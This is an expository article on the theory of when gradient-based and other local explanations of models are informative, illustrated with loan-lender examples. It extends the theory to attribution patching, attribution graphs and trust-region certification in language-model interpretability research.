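An applicant who knows a curvature bound can use a slope to narrow down what a repayment would do. Without a bound, the slope leaves open almost any behaviour a few dollars away. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, turned this contrast into theorems about gradients and other local explanations. They later revised the paper and renamed it *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*

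Günther and colleagues began with an informal conjecture that a model with useful local explanations at every input must already be simple. To prove anything like this, they had to define "useful", so they ask whether an explanation adds anything to what the user already knew. Researchers often ask instead whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects the model and isn't made up. But a faithful explanation can still be uninformative. "The model gave you 50% because its output was 50%" is faithful, but an applicant learns nothing from it.

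### Which models remain possible

Before seeing any output, the user knows only that the model belongs to some class F, such as all linear models or all differentiable functions. The lender then reveals the model's output for one applicant, x₀. The models compatible with that prediction are

F_predict = all g in F with g(x₀) = f(x₀)

Next, the lender reveals an explanation, which may rule out some of these models. The ones that remain are

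F_explain = all g in F_predict with the same explanation at x₀ as f

Suppose we draw n other applicants at random, and a model g gives them the outputs g(x₁), …, g(x_n). The explanation is informative if there is some chance of drawing applicants for whom a model in F_predict gives a list of outputs that no model in F_explain can give. Otherwise, every list of outputs the user thought possible before reading the explanation is still possible afterwards.

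The 2025 version of the paper compared the two sets by their Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of how flexible a class of models is. To calculate it, one gives each sampled input a random label of +1 or −1, finds the model in the class whose outputs agree best with the labels, and averages that best agreement over many draws. An explanation counted as informative if it lowered this average. The revised version treats this as a stricter test, so any explanation that passes it is also informative in the sense above.

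An explanation can rule out some models and still be uninformative. A decision tree sorts inputs into groups with a series of yes-or-no questions and gives every input in a group the same output. Its gradient is zero everywhere except at the borders between groups, where it is undefined. A gradient of zero therefore rules out only the trees with a border exactly at this applicant. For each of those, a tree with the border a cent to one side still fits the explanation and gives all the sampled applicants the same outputs.

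Whether an explanation is informative depends on what the user already knew. If all the models in F were linear with the same known weights, the gradient would add nothing, because the user could already work it out from those weights.

### From linear models to tiny wiggles

For linear models with unknown weights, the gradient is as informative as an explanation can be. It gives the weights, and the output then determines the constant, so only one model remains possible. Even reporting only the largest slope and its feature is informative for this class.

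Günther and colleagues then consider noisy linear functions, which are all the differentiable functions that stay within some small distance ε of a linear one. The second lender's model, which oscillated within 0.7 points of 50% but had a slope of 5 points per thousand dollars, is an example. The gradient is uninformative for this class, however small ε is.

Users can still learn about the models in this class easily without gradients. Suppose an applicant knows that the lender's output stays within half a point of a straight line in income. Comparing the outputs at incomes of 40 and 60 thousand dollars gives the slope of that line to within 0.05 points per thousand dollars, because the difference between the outputs can be off by at most one point over a range of 20 thousand dollars. The gradient at either income wouldn't narrow the range of possible slopes for the line.

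### A bump that changes only the slope

The proof depends on being able to change a model's slope at one input while leaving its outputs almost alone. To do this, we add a small bump to the model:

b(x) = a·(x − x₀) × φ(x)

Here a is the change in slope we want. The function φ equals 1 at x₀, falls smoothly to 0 at a distance r, and stays at 0 beyond that.

The bump is zero at x₀ because x − x₀ is zero there, so the model's output for the applicant stays the same. By the product rule, the bump's slope at x₀ is a × φ(x₀), which equals a, plus a term multiplied by x − x₀, which is zero. The bump therefore changes the model's slope at x₀ by exactly a. Elsewhere inside the radius, x is at most r from x₀ and φ is at most 1, so the output changes by at most a × r in size. With a = 10 and r = 0.001, the slope at x₀ changes by 10 and the output by at most 0.01. We can make the change in output as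 small as we like by shrinking r.

Now let F be the class of all differentiable functions. Take any model g in F_predict and any random sample of other applicants. If the features are continuous, the probability that a sampled applicant is identical to x₀ is zero, so we can choose r smaller than the distance from x₀ to the nearest one. We then set a to the lender's reported gradient minus the gradient of g at x₀. Adding the bump gives g the reported gradient at x₀ while keeping its output there correct and its outputs for the sample unchanged. Every list of outputs that was possible before the explanation is therefore still possible after it, so the gradient is uninformative.

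Restricting a model's output to probabilities between 0 and 1 doesn't make its gradient informative. If the applicant's probability is strictly between 0 and 1, adding a small enough bump keeps the output in that range. The noisy linear functions also have room for a bump, because a × r can be smaller than the distance between g and the edge of its band.

Polynomials can't have a bump of this kind, since a polynomial that is zero beyond some distance is zero everywhere. But if their degree is unlimited, gradients are still uninformative. Suppose the model has one feature and the sample contains three other applicants. Their three outputs, plus the output and slope at x₀, make five conditions. A polynomial of degree four has five coefficients, which is enough to meet them all. A larger sample only needs a higher degree. If we limit both the degree and the size of the coefficients, the gradient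 becomes informative.

### Limiting the slopes is not enough

Limiting how steep a model can be doesn't rule out the bump, because a model can switch from one moderate slope to another within an arbitrarily short distance. Günther and colleagues tried this limit first because the bump seems to rely on steep slopes.

Suppose the lender's output rises by 2 points per thousand dollars of income around our applicant, and no slope in the class may reach 4 points per thousand in either direction. We can change the slope at the applicant's income to −2 while affecting only applicants with nearly the same income. The output now falls at 2 points per thousand for the first dollar of extra income, then rises at 3 points per thousand for the next four dollars. Over the five dollars it gains 0.01 points, as it did before. The same change works for lower incomes, and rounding off the corners to make the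 model differentiable takes only a little more room. Applicants who earn at least six dollars more or less than ours get the same output as before, but the reported slope now has the wrong sign for all of those income differences.

The printed proof uses a fading sine wave instead. Where the wave turns back, its slopes can exceed the limit, so the proof has a gap. Fading the bump out more gradually closes the gap, so the theorem still holds.

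### More gradients, and other kinds of explanation

Collecting more gradients doesn't help. If the lender reports the gradient for a thousand applicants, we can give each a separate bump, with radii small enough that no two bumps overlap and none reaches an applicant in the sample. The same argument works for any finite number of applicants, whether or not there is a limit on the slopes.

This matters for audits, in which people might hope to pool what each has learned. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) considers an auditor or a group of users who combine many decisions and explanations to check them for consistency, and proves upper and lower bounds on the number of queries needed. The paper is concerned with providers who manipulate explanations, but the bump argument applies even if the provider reports every gradient honestly.

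The revised paper proves similar results for three other kinds of explanation:

- SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for trees of limited depth, provided that the sample is large enough.
- A rule that holds for less than 100% of the cases it covers is uninformative for trees of unlimited depth, while a rule that always holds is informative.
- A counterfactual is uninformative for all differentiable functions if it is merely some input with a different classification, but informative if it is the nearest one, because the user then knows that every closer input gets the same classification.

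The result about collecting more explanations does not hold for rules, because two overlapping rules that are uninformative separately can be informative together. Suppose one rule covers 20% of applicants and is right for three quarters of them, and a second rule for the same decision covers half of that group and is right for half of the applicants it covers. Each rule is wrong for 5% of all applicants, so the first rule's errors must all lie in the smaller group, and the first rule always holds for the rest of the larger group.

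### What a curvature bound adds

The gradient becomes informative once the user knows both a limit on the slopes and a curvature bound β, which prevents the five-dollar dip. If the slope at x₀ isn't zero, every model g in F_explain must give outputs above f(x₀) to inputs a short distance uphill. The flipped model 2f(x₀) − g(x) has the same output at x₀ and the same limits on its slopes and curvature, but gives those inputs outputs below f(x₀). The explanation rules out this flipped model, which was possible before. A random sample has some chance of containing only these uphill inputs, which is enough to meet the definition.

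A slope of zero is also informative because it means the output can change by at most (β/2) times the square of the distance, although the direction of any change remains unknown. Before seeing the explanation, the user couldn't rule out a model with a steady nonzero slope, whose output would change by more than that over a short enough distance.

These theorems distinguish between classes of models, but they don't measure how much a user learns from a gradient. The two lenders show how much this can vary. Both report a probability of 50% and a gain of 5 percentage points per thousand dollars of debt repaid, but β is about 0.0038 for the first and 0.4 for the second. The table shows the probabilities that the error bound allows after a repayment.

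| Repayment | First lender | Second lender |
|---|---|---|
| $250 | 51.2% to 51.3% | 50.0% to 52.5% |
| $1,000 | 54.8% to 55.2% | 35% to 75% |
| $2,000 | 59.2% to 60.8% | 0% to 100% |
| $10,000 | 81% to 100% | 0% to 100% |

The gradient is informative in both columns. At the first lender, the applicant gets a good forecast for a repayment of $2,000 and a rough one for $10,000. At the second, the error bound doesn't rule out any outcome for a repayment of $2,000, so the applicant would do better to ask for the model's output.

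The gradient is fully informative when β is zero, because the model is then linear, and becomes uninformative as β grows without limit. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that they leave open which values in between are low enough for explanations to be useful in practice. They consider informativeness necessary for a useful explanation but not sufficient, and their framework doesn't identify what a person could learn from an informative explanation, or how. They see this as a strength of the negative results, because no chart or training can recover information that an explanation doesn't contain. It also makes the positive results weaker than they might sound. For example, the specialists who had exact logistic coefficients still answered "don't know."

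### Possible is not the same as likely

The definition concerns what a user can rule out with certainty, but a user may be satisfied with being right most of the time. Suppose that of every 100 lenders who report this output and this slope, 99 have gently curved models and one has a model with a tiny dip at the applicant's position. A user who trusts the sign of the slope for a repayment of $500 will be right at least 99 times out of 100. The gradient is still uninformative for the class of all differentiable functions, because the definition doesn't account for how rare the model with the dip is.

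A gradient may well be more informative than a guess when the model is simple. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that this is why gradients sometimes beat guessing in their experiments on tabular data. But they see no way to know in advance, without strong additional knowledge, whether a method will work for a given task.

Good odds may not be enough for the uses Günther and colleagues have in mind: audits, regulation and high-risk decisions, where they want people to be able to verify or contest an explanation. An applicant who challenges a bank's refusal needs to know about that bank's model, and evidence about 99 other lenders is weak grounds for a complaint. Günther and colleagues conclude that local explanations are unsuitable for such purposes unless the developer also vouches that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable around the input. In 2025 they applied this to Article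 86 of the EU's AI Act, which establishes a right to an explanation, and found it hard to imagine that current methods could be appropriate under it. That is a judgment about what the law should require, and the theorems support it only if the law requires explanations that justify firm conclusions about other cases.

The results also hold mathematically when everyone cooperates, for example when developers debug their own model. But they matter less in practice in that case, because a developer can run the model on other inputs.

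### Whether real networks belong to the bad classes

Training selects a model from a limited class of functions, not from all differentiable functions. A network with a fixed architecture, smooth activation functions and bounded weights has a finite β on any bounded set of inputs. Strictly speaking, its gradient is therefore informative to anyone who knows those limits.

In practice this guarantee is often too loose to help, because the bounds multiply from layer to layer. If each of ten layers can increase the distance between two inputs by a factor of up to three, the bound for the whole network is 3¹⁰, or 59,049. A trained network may be far smoother than this, but a user who knows only its design can't assume so.

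ReLU networks have no finite β, but a related theorem covers models made of flat pieces. The gradient is informative if the user knows where the borders between the pieces are, because it then gives the model's exact slopes throughout the piece containing the input. The borders in a ReLU network depend on its weights, so a user who has only a gradient doesn't know where the borders are.

A model with bounded curvature can still perform well. Günther and colleagues point to other researchers' image classifiers, which have both high accuracy and low curvature. Their original title, which reserves informative explanations for "simple functions", is easy to misread because "simple" here refers to curvature. A capable image classifier can be simple enough by this standard, even though a straight line with microscopic wiggles is not.

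### Explanations of one decision only

Günther and colleagues argue against the view that a local explanation is meant only to give the reasons for one decision, and not to reveal anything about other inputs. They say that every widely used method examines the model's behaviour away from the input, either very close by, as gradients do, or further away, as SHAP does. If that behaviour affects the explanation, the explanation must restrict which behaviours are possible, and one can ask by how much. They also doubt that anyone could judge explanations formally while treating each one in isolation.

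The reply is convincing for the applicant, who is asking about another input when they ask about paying off debt. It is less convincing for an auditor who wants to know whether a model reacts to a forbidden feature such as age. A non-zero slope for age at one input proves that the model does. Under the definition, this gradient is still uninformative for the class of all differentiable functions, because the reaction could be confined to an age range of a few hours and affect nobody else in a sample. The auditor therefore can't conclude from the gradient that the model treats any other applicant differently because of age.

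### Why gradients can succeed for small enough changes

The negative theorems show that a user can learn nothing from a gradient about a model's outputs, even very close to the input. This appears to contradict the proposition by Bilodeau and colleagues that a user can tell perfectly from a gradient whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in the input.

A differentiable model's gradient at an input is a good guide to how the output changes within some distance δ of that input, but δ depends on the model. No single δ works for every differentiable model, because a bump much narrower than δ can make the gradient a bad guide over that distance.

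In the proposition, the user must decide whether the output stays within δε/2 of its current value or moves by more than δε, where ε sets how fast a change counts as significant. If δ is 1 and ε is 0.1, the user has to tell a change of at most 0.05 from one of more than 0.1. A flat model with our bump of slope 10 and radius 0.001 changes by at most 0.01, while a straight line with a slope of 10 changes by 10 over a distance of 1. Both models have the same output and gradient at x₀, so the user can't use the gradient to distinguish them, even though the correct answers are opposite. Choosing a smaller δ doesn't help, because we can shrink the bump to match.

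As printed, the proposition gives a single δ for the whole class of models, but the example shows that no single δ works for the class of all differentiable functions. The proof supports only the weaker claim that each model has its own δ, which is compatible with everything Günther and colleagues prove.

With a curvature bound, one δ does work for every model in the class. The straight-line error over a distance δ is at most βδ²/2, and the gradient separates the two answers as long as

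δ ≤ ε/(2β)

An applicant might want to know whether repaying debt changes the probability by more than 1 point per thousand dollars or by less than half a point. The gradient is enough to distinguish these cases for any δ up to about $1,300 in models with the first lender's β, but only up to $12.50 in models with the second lender's β.

For image networks, changes small enough for the guarantee to hold may be too small to test. In their main results, Bilodeau and colleagues changed each feature by up to 10% of its range, and they found similar results with changes between 1% and 50%. Below 1%, they ran into the limits of computer arithmetic, and the model's output didn't change at all. Lee and colleagues' median digit image left its linear region when one pixel changed by about half a percent. The two teams used different networks, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that even the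 smallest changes in Bilodeau and colleagues' experiment could have been too large for the guarantee.

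## Linear estimates inside language models

Researchers who study the internals of language models often use the same straight-line approximation. Unlike the loan applicant, they can rerun the model to measure an estimate's error, so their field has many direct measurements of how well slopes predict changes of ordinary size.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Its layers contain attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and small networks called MLPs, whose neurons process the information at each token. A component's activation is what it computes for a given text. Researchers want to find the few components, among thousands or millions, that drive a particular behaviour, such as recalling that Barcelona is in Spain.

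### Activation patching and attribution patching

Activation patching is the most direct way to test whether a component matters for an answer. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, used a prompt that asks for Barcelona's country and a matching prompt about Beijing. The researcher runs the model on both prompts, then reruns the Barcelona prompt with one component's activation replaced by its value from the Beijing prompt. If "Spain" becomes much less likely, the component matters for this answer.

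Write a for the component's activation on the first prompt, a′ for its activation on the second, and M for the output that the researcher measures. The effect of the patch is

M(a′) − M(a)

Every component needs its own run. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Attribution patching avoids these runs by estimating the effect from the gradient:

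∇M(a)·(a′ − a)

Running the model once on each prompt and computing gradients once gives an estimate for every component. This is the same first-order Taylor approximation, applied to internal activations instead of input features. The change from a to a′ is rarely tiny, because the two activations come from different real prompts.

### A saturated attention head

An attention head has a query at the current token and a key at each earlier token. The dot product of the query with a token's key is that token's score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Kramár and colleagues point out that if only one key changes, the token's weight follows the same S-shaped curve as the lender's probability of repayment.

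Suppose an attention head attends to two tokens with scores of 8 and 0. The first token's weight is 1/(1 + e⁻⁸), or 0.9997, and the slope of the weight with respect to its score is 0.000335. Patching in a different key lowers that score from 8 to −2. The linear estimate is that the weight falls by 0.0034, but it actually falls by 0.88. If the model's output rises by 5 for each unit of weight, the estimated effect on the output is −0.017 and the real effect is −4.40, more than 260 times as large.

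| Method | Change in weight | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Slope at the starting score | −0.003 | −0.02 |
| Slope and second derivative at the starting score | −0.020 | −0.10 |
| Average of five slopes along the way | −0.892 | −4.46 |
| Softmax recomputed, slope for the rest | −0.880 | −4.40 |
| Real patch | −0.880 | −4.40 |

The second derivative hardly helps, because the curve is almost flat and almost straight at a score of 8. Averaging the slopes at scores of 7, 5, 3, 1 and −1 works much better. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) applies this averaging, which comes from Integrated Gradients, to the connections between components. Using gradients from m points makes the method m times slower in theory.

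The fourth row shows the remedy that Kramár and colleagues propose for keys and queries, which is to recompute the attention weights exactly and use slopes only for the rest of the network. In this example, the answer is exactly right because everything after the softmax is linear.

Reversing the example produces the opposite error. At a score of −2, the slope is 0.105, so by the linear estimate, raising the score to 8 would add 1.05 to a weight of 0.12 and take it above its maximum of 1.

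### What real patches revealed

Kramár and colleagues compared estimates with real patches in Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They ranked components by estimated effect and then patched them in that order. Attribution patching found the most important components with less compute than any alternative they tried, such as patching many components at once.

The linear estimate also missed some important components. Many were keys and queries in saturated attention heads. Others had two large effects that nearly cancelled. Suppose a component raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a total of +1. If the estimate of the second effect is 10% too large, the estimated total is only +0.1. The researchers disrupt such cancellations by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

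Underestimates do more harm in this procedure than overestimates, because a researcher who patches an overrated component sees the mistake at once but may never patch an underrated one. Kramár and colleagues therefore also patch random subsets of the low-ranked components, which gives a statistical upper limit on any effect they have missed.

Finding important components is easier than predicting the size of their effects. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports that estimates for connections explained only 27% of the variation in the real effects and were typically about twice as large as those effects. In the outlying cases it examines, the effect levelled off as activations moved from their values on the first prompt to those on the second, so estimates based on the initial slope were too large.

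Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the errors in models with up to 9 billion parameters. The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest real effects, as a percentage of the range of real effects. In the names task, Michael and Jessica are together, Michael gives a drink, and the model has to work out who received it. The facts task tests factual recall. The corrections add a second-derivative term, either once or in five smaller steps.

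| Model and task | Slope only | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

In the names task, five steps removed most of the error for two of the three models. In the facts task, neither correction helped much. The researchers changed the facts prompts more crudely, replacing a token with a random one instead of swapping names, but that can't be the whole explanation. They made the same kind of change in a number-comparison task, where Llama's error was only 19.5% before correction and 6.5% after five steps.

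Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the rest of the network rather than to the component itself. The curvature of the output with respect to an activation was 2 to 66 times the curvature of the component's own function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. An earlier suspected source of error was LayerNorm, a step that rescales activations. But *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) removed it from GPT-2 Small and found that attribution patching was no more accurate than before.

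The size of the second-derivative term can also serve as a warning. Zhang and Wang divide it by the first-order estimate and recommend distrusting estimates with a ratio above 0.3. In the softmax example the ratio is 5, so the estimate is correctly flagged even though the correction fails. One GPT-2 head ranked 7th by real effect but 27th by estimate, and its ratio of 1.32 was well above the threshold. On Pythia-410M, the 0.3 threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, though nearly two thirds of its warnings were false alarms. The method would give no warning on the flat part of a ReLU, where the first and second derivatives are both zero.

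Linear estimates that are accurate in one model may be inaccurate in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares estimated effects with the effects of real patches in models that control robots. In one of them, π0.5, the correlation was 0.089, which is indistinguishable from zero. One type of input change had the largest positive estimated effect, but its real effect was negative.

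### Correcting many estimates with a few patches

Patching a component shows its true effect, and therefore the error in its estimate. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use those errors to improve the estimates they haven't checked. They patch a representative sample of neurons, take the median error and add it to every unchecked estimate, because many errors within one prompt have the same sign. They use the rest of their budget of 256 patches per layer on the neurons with the largest estimates.

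On Gemma-2-9B, this correction lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time only on the largest estimates. The reduction was 14% to 18% on Qwen3-32B, where 256 patches cover about 1% of a layer's neurons. The sample has to be representative, because when the researchers took the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates instead, the correction made the estimates worse in eight of nine settings.

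Zhang and colleagues also tried using the errors measured on earlier prompts to correct the estimates for later ones. This cut the error in each component's average effect by 75% to 79% for factual recall, but raised it by 52% for the names task on one model. Even a correction based on real measurements therefore needs testing on each task where it is used.

### Attribution graphs

Researchers can also alter the model to make the slopes exact, instead of correcting them. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic do this in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) to draw attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how a model's internal features led to its next token on one prompt.

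Researchers first train a substitute for the MLPs, built from features that are easier for people to interpret, such as one that responds to the word "digital". The substitute is imperfect, so they add error terms that make it match the original model exactly on a chosen prompt. They then fix the attention weights and the divisors used in normalisation at their values on that prompt. The input to each feature is then exactly the sum of contributions from earlier features, and each contribution is a slope multiplied by an activation.

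The result is exact for the altered model but describes the original only locally. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation. In the softmax example, the graph would show what information the head carried from the first token. Changing the key would have no effect in the graph, because the attention weight stays at 0.9997, but in the real model the same change shifts the output by −4.40.

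On some prompts, this leaves out the most interesting part. Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces the answer to the earlier word "Sally" but doesn't show why the attention heads picked out that word. The graph for a multiple-choice question also doesn't show how the model found the right option. The error terms can also hide a lot. For a garbled request to write malware, they made up almost everything in the part of the graph that covered the request.

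In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) split each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one in the query and one in the key. The score is a product of the query and the key, so a feature's effect depends on the features on the other side. As with the function x₁x₂, one number per feature would not be enough. For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the pairs suggested that certain heads attend to names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers suppressed the matching features in those heads' keys, the model stopped answering "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

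The pairs explain a token's score before the softmax, but not how that score compares with those of other tokens. This version of the method also loses exact linearity in the MLPs, so its slopes may be accurate only for inputs very close to the prompt.

### Checking the graphs

Ameisen and colleagues treat a graph as a set of hypotheses and test them by changing features in the original model. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph showed one path for the last digit and others for the rough size of the answer. When the researchers reversed the sign of the features for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98 instead of 95. Only the last digit changed, as the graph implied.

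Across 20 prompts, they also found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence of one feature on another in the graph and the effect of switching the first feature off. They then made the same changes in the altered and original models. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the effects.

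These tests are less demanding than ordinary activation patching. The researchers keep the attention weights fixed while they change a feature, so they don't test what the graph leaves out. They acknowledge that direct links are then almost certain to pass, and that only the indirect effects are a real test. They also typically change several features at once and choose the range of layers that gives the largest effect. The tests therefore provide better support for a graph's broad account than for the number on any one link. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) offers software for making such graphs of other developers' models, and describes the graphs as "(partially)" revealing a model's steps.

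### Attributions turned into sentences

Most users of language models will never see a graph, but they could read a sentence such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested whether sentences like this help predict a model's answers. They asked three language models 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about a single passage. A predictor saw both questions and the model's answer to the first, then predicted the model's answer to the second, once without an explanation of the first answer and once with one.

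The predictor was another language model, GPT-5-mini, and no people took part. The attributions came from a version of SHAP that removes parts of the passage and measures the effect, so the experiment did not test gradients. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of answers the predictor got exactly right.

| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
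|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Attributions reworded by a language model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Model's own explanation after answering | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Model's step-by-step reasoning | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

Naming a single word did not help the predictor, but quoting a whole sentence helped a good deal. Because the predictor never saw the passage, a quoted sentence may have helped by containing the answer to the second question, which would teach the predictor about the passage rather than the model. A randomly chosen sentence added 4.5 points for Llama, which supports this explanation. The most influential sentence helped much more, but it might also be the sentence that most questions are about.

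The results for step-by-step reasoning have the same weakness. Qwen's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's answers by 22.8 points, almost as much as Llama's own reasoning did. The gain from the most influential sentence also depended on the predictor, falling from 16.9 points to 3.9 for Llama when DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5-mini.

Hong and Roth also trained a smaller model to imitate each of the three models, with or without explanations in its training data. At test time, the imitator saw the passage but no explanation. Including the most influential sentences in training changed its accuracy by between −1.0 and +0.2 points. Imitating a model is a different task from reading an explanation, but these results provide no evidence that the imitator learned anything lasting from the sentences about how the models behave.

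### What the loan applicant can't do

Neither a researcher with the slope from the saturated head nor a loan applicant with a slope for debt can tell from the slope alone whether it is nearly right or hundreds of times too small. The researcher can find out by running the model once more, and the applicant could find out if the bank reran its model with $10,000 less debt.

A rerun is reliable only for the change it tests. The result for $10,000 doesn't show what would happen at $5,000, just as a patch between Barcelona and Beijing may not generalize to other cities. But testing another change takes only one more run, and a handful of runs would show whether the slope is usable over the range the applicant cares about.

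Language-model researchers use slopes, even though they are unreliable, to decide which activations to patch, because patching billions of them would take too much compute. A loan form has perhaps a few dozen features, so the bank could rerun its model for every change an applicant is likely to consider. It therefore has much less reason to offer a slope instead of the model's actual output.

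## Repairs and alternatives

Suppose an applicant who earns $40,000 wants to know whether earning $10,000 more would help. At the first lender, which uses a logistic regression, the probability of repayment would rise from 50% to 73.1%. At a third lender, the output rises by 2 points per thousand dollars of income from $20,000 to $45,000, where it peaks at 60%, then falls steadily to 20% at $60,000. The same raise would lower the output there from 50% to 46.7%. The gradients at $40,000 predict gains of 25 points at the first lender and 20 points at the third.

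### Slopes for a wider neighbourhood

SmoothGrad and LIME replace the slope at a point with one that describes a larger area. This helps with models that have tiny wiggles, such as the second lender's, whose output stays within 0.7 points of 50% but has a slope of 5 points per thousand dollars of debt repaid. Averaging that slope over random changes in debt with a standard deviation of $100 lowers it to 3.6 points. With $250 it drops to 0.7, and with $500 it is almost zero, which correctly reflects how little the model's output changes with debt.

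The applicant would see only one of these numbers, with no sign of how much noise produced it. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau and colleagues tested both SmoothGrad and LIME using noise with a variance of 0.1. For pixels that run from 0 to 1, that is a standard deviation of nearly a third of the range from black to white.

LIME's neighbourhood depends on a setting called the kernel width. At the third lender, a line fitted to incomes within $5,000 of the applicant's has a slope of 2 points per thousand dollars. The slope falls to 1.27 for incomes within $10,000 and to 0.52 for incomes within $20,000. All three lines wrongly predict that the $10,000 raise would help.

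According to *Green LIME* (2025), LIME's kernel width should be small if the model is highly non-linear, but someone who doesn't know the model's shape may find it impossible to choose a sensible width. Some variants of LIME choose it automatically. One of them, OptiLIME, balances how stable the explanation is against how well it fits (*Which LIME should I trust?*, 2025). In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) say that the width is especially hard to set when there are many features, and that this makes LIME's explanations less stable and reliable. They also cite a theoretical study showing that changing one of LIME's settings can make an important feature's coefficient vanish.

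A good average fit doesn't guarantee a good fit near the user's own case. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, fitted logistic regressions to a neural network around 50 points where the network was almost undecided between two classes. The mean squared error in the predicted probability was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.109 close to the point being explained. Only 4.3% of the test points were that close, so they hardly affected the average. A network's output often changes quickly where it is undecided, which made these cases hard, but people refused by a narrow margin are in the same position.

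Measuring fit also doesn't show whether an explanation depends on how the program drew its samples. In another experiment, on census data, Burger shuffled the sampled values of some or all features and refitted LIME's linear model. The most important feature changed in 16% to 20% of cases, compared with 8% when the program drew a new sample in the same way. The error on real neighbouring cases hardly changed. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) similarly found that LIME's reported fit stayed almost constant while its attributions changed.

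### Adding up slopes along a path

Integrated Gradients repairs the failure caused by saturation. In the earlier one-feature example, the gradient is zero at x = 2, but the average gradient between 0 and 2 is 0.5. Multiplying that average by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is what x contributed compared with a baseline of 0. But a user can't tell from this attribution that raising x further would not change the output.

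Even for simple curves, an attribution's sign is a poor guide to whether a small increase in the input raises or lowers the output. Bilodeau and colleagues prove this for models such as f(x) = ax² − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. For an input of x = 1 and a baseline whose values average 0 and whose squares average 0.6, the attribution is 0.4a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. Their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30% of the time.

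The choice of baseline also affects the result. In experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues, Integrated Gradients generally did worse with a baseline of zeros, which was the average input for the tabular data, than with a baseline of each feature's minimum. They saw no way to know the right baseline in advance without strong knowledge of the data and the model.

Integrated Gradients does work for the loan applicant if the baseline is the same applicant with an income of $50,000. At the third lender, income then gets an attribution of +3.3 points, which means that the raise would lower the model's output by 3.3 points. Because only income differs, the completeness axiom makes this attribution equal to the difference between the two outputs, so the lender could get it by running the model once at $50,000, without calculating any slopes. Integrated Gradients adds information only when several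 features change together and the user wants to divide the total effect among them.

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting choices such as the baseline, the path and the neighbourhood. This would help other researchers interpret the scores, but an applicant would need a plainer statement, such as "this figure compares you with someone who earns $60,000".

### Stating a range and an error

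A bank could keep the slope and add the range over which it holds. *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that searches for such a range. The program samples points in a box around the input and checks whether the explanation's error stays within a chosen tolerance. If it does at every sampled point, the program tries a larger box. Otherwise, it tries a smaller one. The program needs only the model's outputs.

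With a tolerance of 5 points, the slope for income holds for changes of up to about $14,200 at the first lender and $6,100 at the third. The $10,000 raise is inside the first lender's range and outside the third's, so the applicant would know to distrust the prediction for the third lender. The tolerance has to be strict, though. Dhurandhar and colleagues allowed errors of up to 0.25 in their main experiments. A tolerance of 25 points would extend the third lender's range to about $10,400, which includes the $10,000 raise, even though the slope predicts a gain of 20 points for that raise and the model gives a loss of 3.3.

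Sampling can also miss a small region where the explanation fails. If the explanation's error exceeds the tolerance in 1% of a box, 100 random queries will all miss that region 37% of the time, while at least one of 1,000 queries will almost certainly land in it.

Certified boxes shrink as the number of features grows, because the errors from each feature add up. In a test with a made-up model, where every slope in the explanation was too small by a quarter, the largest valid box extended 1 unit in each direction with one feature but only 0.0001 units with 10,000 features. An applicant who plans to change only their income would get a more useful range if the bank varied income alone.

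Dhurandhar and colleagues show that if the bank knows a limit on the model's slopes, it can guarantee a small range without any queries. For the first lender and a tolerance of 5 points, that range is $1,000. Over that distance the model and the straight line can each move by at most 2.5 points, so they can't end up more than 5 points apart, even if the line's slope has the wrong sign. A curvature bound guarantees a much larger range, about $10,200.

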